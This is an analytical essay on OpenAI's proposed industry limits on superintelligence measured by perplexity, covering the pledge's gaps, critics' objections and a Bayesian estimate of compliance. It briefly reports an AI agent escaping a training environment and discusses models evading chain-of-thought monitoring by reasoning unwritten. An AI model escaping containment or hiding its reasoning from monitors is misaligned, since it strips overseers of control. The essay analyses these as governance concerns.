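On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed an extreme-scenario commitment for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. No lab has had to keep the commitment yet, so an evaluator can judge it only by its terms and the record of similar promises.

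The proposal's two principles are that the limits can loosen over time and that a lab must show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes one. The proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. In it, he argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and gave OpenAI's own scores.

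### Filling in the six parts

| Part | What OpenAI has proposed | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A limit based on perplexity and other measurements | The number, and the other measurements |
| Action | Do not cross the limit until safeguards are sufficient | What a lab would have to show |
| Who decides | Society decides how far AI should exceed people | Who checks each lab's scores |
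| Escape clause | None | Whether a lab must comply if a rival refuses to join |
| Amendment | Limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve | Who approves a change |
| Breach | Nothing | Any penalty |

Pachocki came closest to giving a number. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not propose this range as the limit. His example of what labs might have to achieve before crossing a limit was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

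OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, suggests how labs could demonstrate their safeguards. It says labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration.

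OpenAI's leaders have long said that labs should not settle such questions alone. They wanted the public to set the limits democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. But the November proposal does not name anyone to check that labs follow the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

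Most importantly, the pledge leaves unclear whether OpenAI would keep to a limit if other labs did not. In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) took him to mean that each lab could adopt the limits individually. But Pachocki asked for an industry standard, and the November text argues that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. If OpenAI means to comply only when its rivals do, one rival's refusal could keep the pledge from ever taking effect.

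The amendment rule is also very loose. If "human abilities" include what people can do with AI tools, every better model could justify a higher limit. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. That would give outsiders an explanation of a change but no power to block it.

In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right about the current text, because no lab could break it. But OpenAI staff had said that Pachocki's essay was not a specific proposal, and gaps in a first draft are less worrying than they would be in a signed commitment.

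### How perplexity would work as a trigger

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that a passage has four tokens, and that the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of that product, averaged over the four tokens by taking the fourth root:

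256^(1/4) = 4.

A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's scores have recently improved much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. At the new pace, models would pass through Pachocki's whole range in

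0.02 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.13 years,

or about seven weeks. At the old pace it would have taken 11 months. Labs that spent a year negotiating a limit might find that their models had already passed it.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power, the trigger that lawmakers have used, because it also reflects improvements from more efficient training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports an Anthropic co-founder's statement that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. A limit at 10²⁶, the figure in California's SB 53, would have missed these models, including ones that advanced the frontier.

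Comparing labs is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. If a model gave the same passage the same overall probability of 1/256 but read it as eight tokens, its perplexity would be

256^(1/8) = 2,

half as high, although it predicted the passage equally well. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and measuring per character would indeed remove most of the distortion. But the labs would also need to use the same test text, and OpenAI's came from its own codebase.

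*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that, even on the same text, a more accurate model can score worse if its confidence has risen too much relative to its accuracy.

### Kaplan's objections and the possible replies

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's scores on 4 December. He also objected on three grounds to using pretraining loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail.

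First, the score does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 against 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress in that time.

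Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could change its training to worsen the score without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but accepts that a lab could easily sabotage its score on a known set of text. An outside judge with a secret test set would make this harder.

Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

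Pachocki's proposal partly addresses these objections because it would base limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan suggests three: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. OpenAI's idea of requiring safety documentation for reinforcement learning would also cover some of what perplexity misses.

Perplexity is also worth keeping as one of the measures. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) suggests that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. That is relevant to OpenAI's first limit, which OpenAI wants to base on whether people can still monitor models. Labs can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins. But changes to a model's architecture can increase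 unwritten reasoning further, so labs would still need to test directly whether they can monitor a model. Perplexity would work better as an early warning than as the only trigger.

These changes would not satisfy Zach Stein-Perlman, who objects in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that labs would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited at a limit. If somebody stole those algorithms, the slowdown could end suddenly. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to show that it is safe to resume, in which case a lab would have to choose between a very long wait and a weak standard of proof.

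### Combining the evidence

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to turn these findings into an estimate. The evaluator starts with the odds that a company will keep its promise, which are the chance that it will divided by the chance that it won't. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator then multiplies the odds by how common that evidence is among companies that would keep the promise, divided by how common it is among those that would break it.

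Here are some invented figures:

| Evidence | Among companies that would keep the promise | Among companies that would break it | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early spending on safeguards | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| An outside judge | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| Freedom to amend the promise | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Suppose that the record of comparable promises suggests a 20% chance of success, which means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A company that has spent early, accepted an outside judge and kept the freedom to amend its promise then has odds of

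0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375,

and the chance that it keeps the promise is 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. The good signs and the bad one largely cancel out.

Changing the inputs shows which disagreements matter:

| | Starting at 10% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors as above | 14% | 27% | 50% |
| The company would have spent the money anyway (factor of 1) | 8% | 16% | 33% |
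| The company cannot amend the promise freely (factor of 1.75) | 37% | 57% | 78% |

The factors are judgements, because no one has data on dozens of companies reaching a trigger like this. They may also depend on one another. An outside judge is worth much less if the company can delete the rule after an unwelcome ruling. If freedom to amend makes the judge worthless, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1, and the estimate falls from 27% back to 20%. Pressure from the same regulator might also have led to both the early spending and the outside judge, in which case multiplying the two factors counts that pressure twice.

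For OpenAI's proposal, suppose that the labs adopted a limit with the current gaps. OpenAI has spent heavily on monitoring, but it had other reasons to do so after the Hugging Face breach, so a factor of 1.2 seems fairer than 2. The proposal has no outside judge and no restriction on amendments. Starting from 20% again, the odds are

0.25 × 1.2 × 0.79 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12,

which is a chance of about 11% that OpenAI would keep to the limit. The labs also have to adopt one in the first place. If the chance of that is one in three, the chance that they adopt a limit and OpenAI keeps to it is only about 4%.

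Most of this pessimism comes from gaps that OpenAI and the other labs could fill. If a pledge had an outside judge and the lab could not change the limit on its own, the 11% would rise to 44%.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count an untested record as compliance. If the labs set a limit 0.2 below the log-perplexity of their best models, they would take more than a year to reach it at the recent pace, and every lab would comply in the meantime without doing anything. Evaluators make this mistake when they praise a clean record without saying how close any model came to the limit.

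Revising a pledge isn't necessarily a betrayal, though some critics treat it as one. A perplexity limit would need revisions, for example to correct for the way different models split text into tokens. That correction would be fair even though it would make Anthropic's models look further from the limit. Adding Kaplan's measures would probably make the limit stricter. To show that a company was trying to escape its pledge, a critic needs to say which way each revision moved the trigger and how close the company was to it.

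A delay doesn't prove restraint either. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a competitive disadvantage, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. A company with no intention of respecting a limit might have done the same. Anthropic's six-week delay is somewhat better evidence. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, and was not a response to a specific security incident. The evaluator should ask what rule required a delay, and what the company would have done without it.

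Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This promise applies to every such model, so if the company publishes the dates, outsiders can soon check whether it keeps it. Waiting two weeks is a small sacrifice, though, so keeping this promise would be little evidence that the company would pause for a year.

Finally, an evaluator who asks only whether labs will keep a promise can miss its other benefits. Pachocki published scores for 13 models even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. Two days later, METR's researchers used the scores to show how sharply pretraining had accelerated. Within two weeks, Anthropic had published its own scores, including those of three unreleased models. Outsiders can use this information even if the labs never agree on a limit.

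### What should change the estimate most

The most informative event would be a lab reaching a published limit and holding back a valuable model when no recent scandal had given it another reason to stop. If 80% of companies that would keep the promise would do this, compared with 10% of those that would break it, seeing a company do it would multiply the odds that it will keep its promise by 8. That would raise the 11% estimate for OpenAI to about 49%.

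Before the pledge binds, the most useful sign that the labs are serious would be a specific number for the first limit, set while every lab's models were still well short of it. The labs would also have to say whether the limit applies if one of them refuses to join. Giving an outside body the text of the test, access to the models and a veto over any loosening of the terms would matter more than another public statement of support.

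The clearest warning would be a lab loosening the limit, or switching to an easier test, just before one of its models would have crossed the limit. If 10% of companies that would keep the promise did this, compared with 60% of those that would break it, seeing it would multiply the odds that the promise will be kept by one sixth. Even for the improved version of the proposal, the probability would then fall from 44% to about 12%. A sudden shift of computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning would be a subtler warning, because a lab could keep its perplexity score within the limit while its models became more dangerous.
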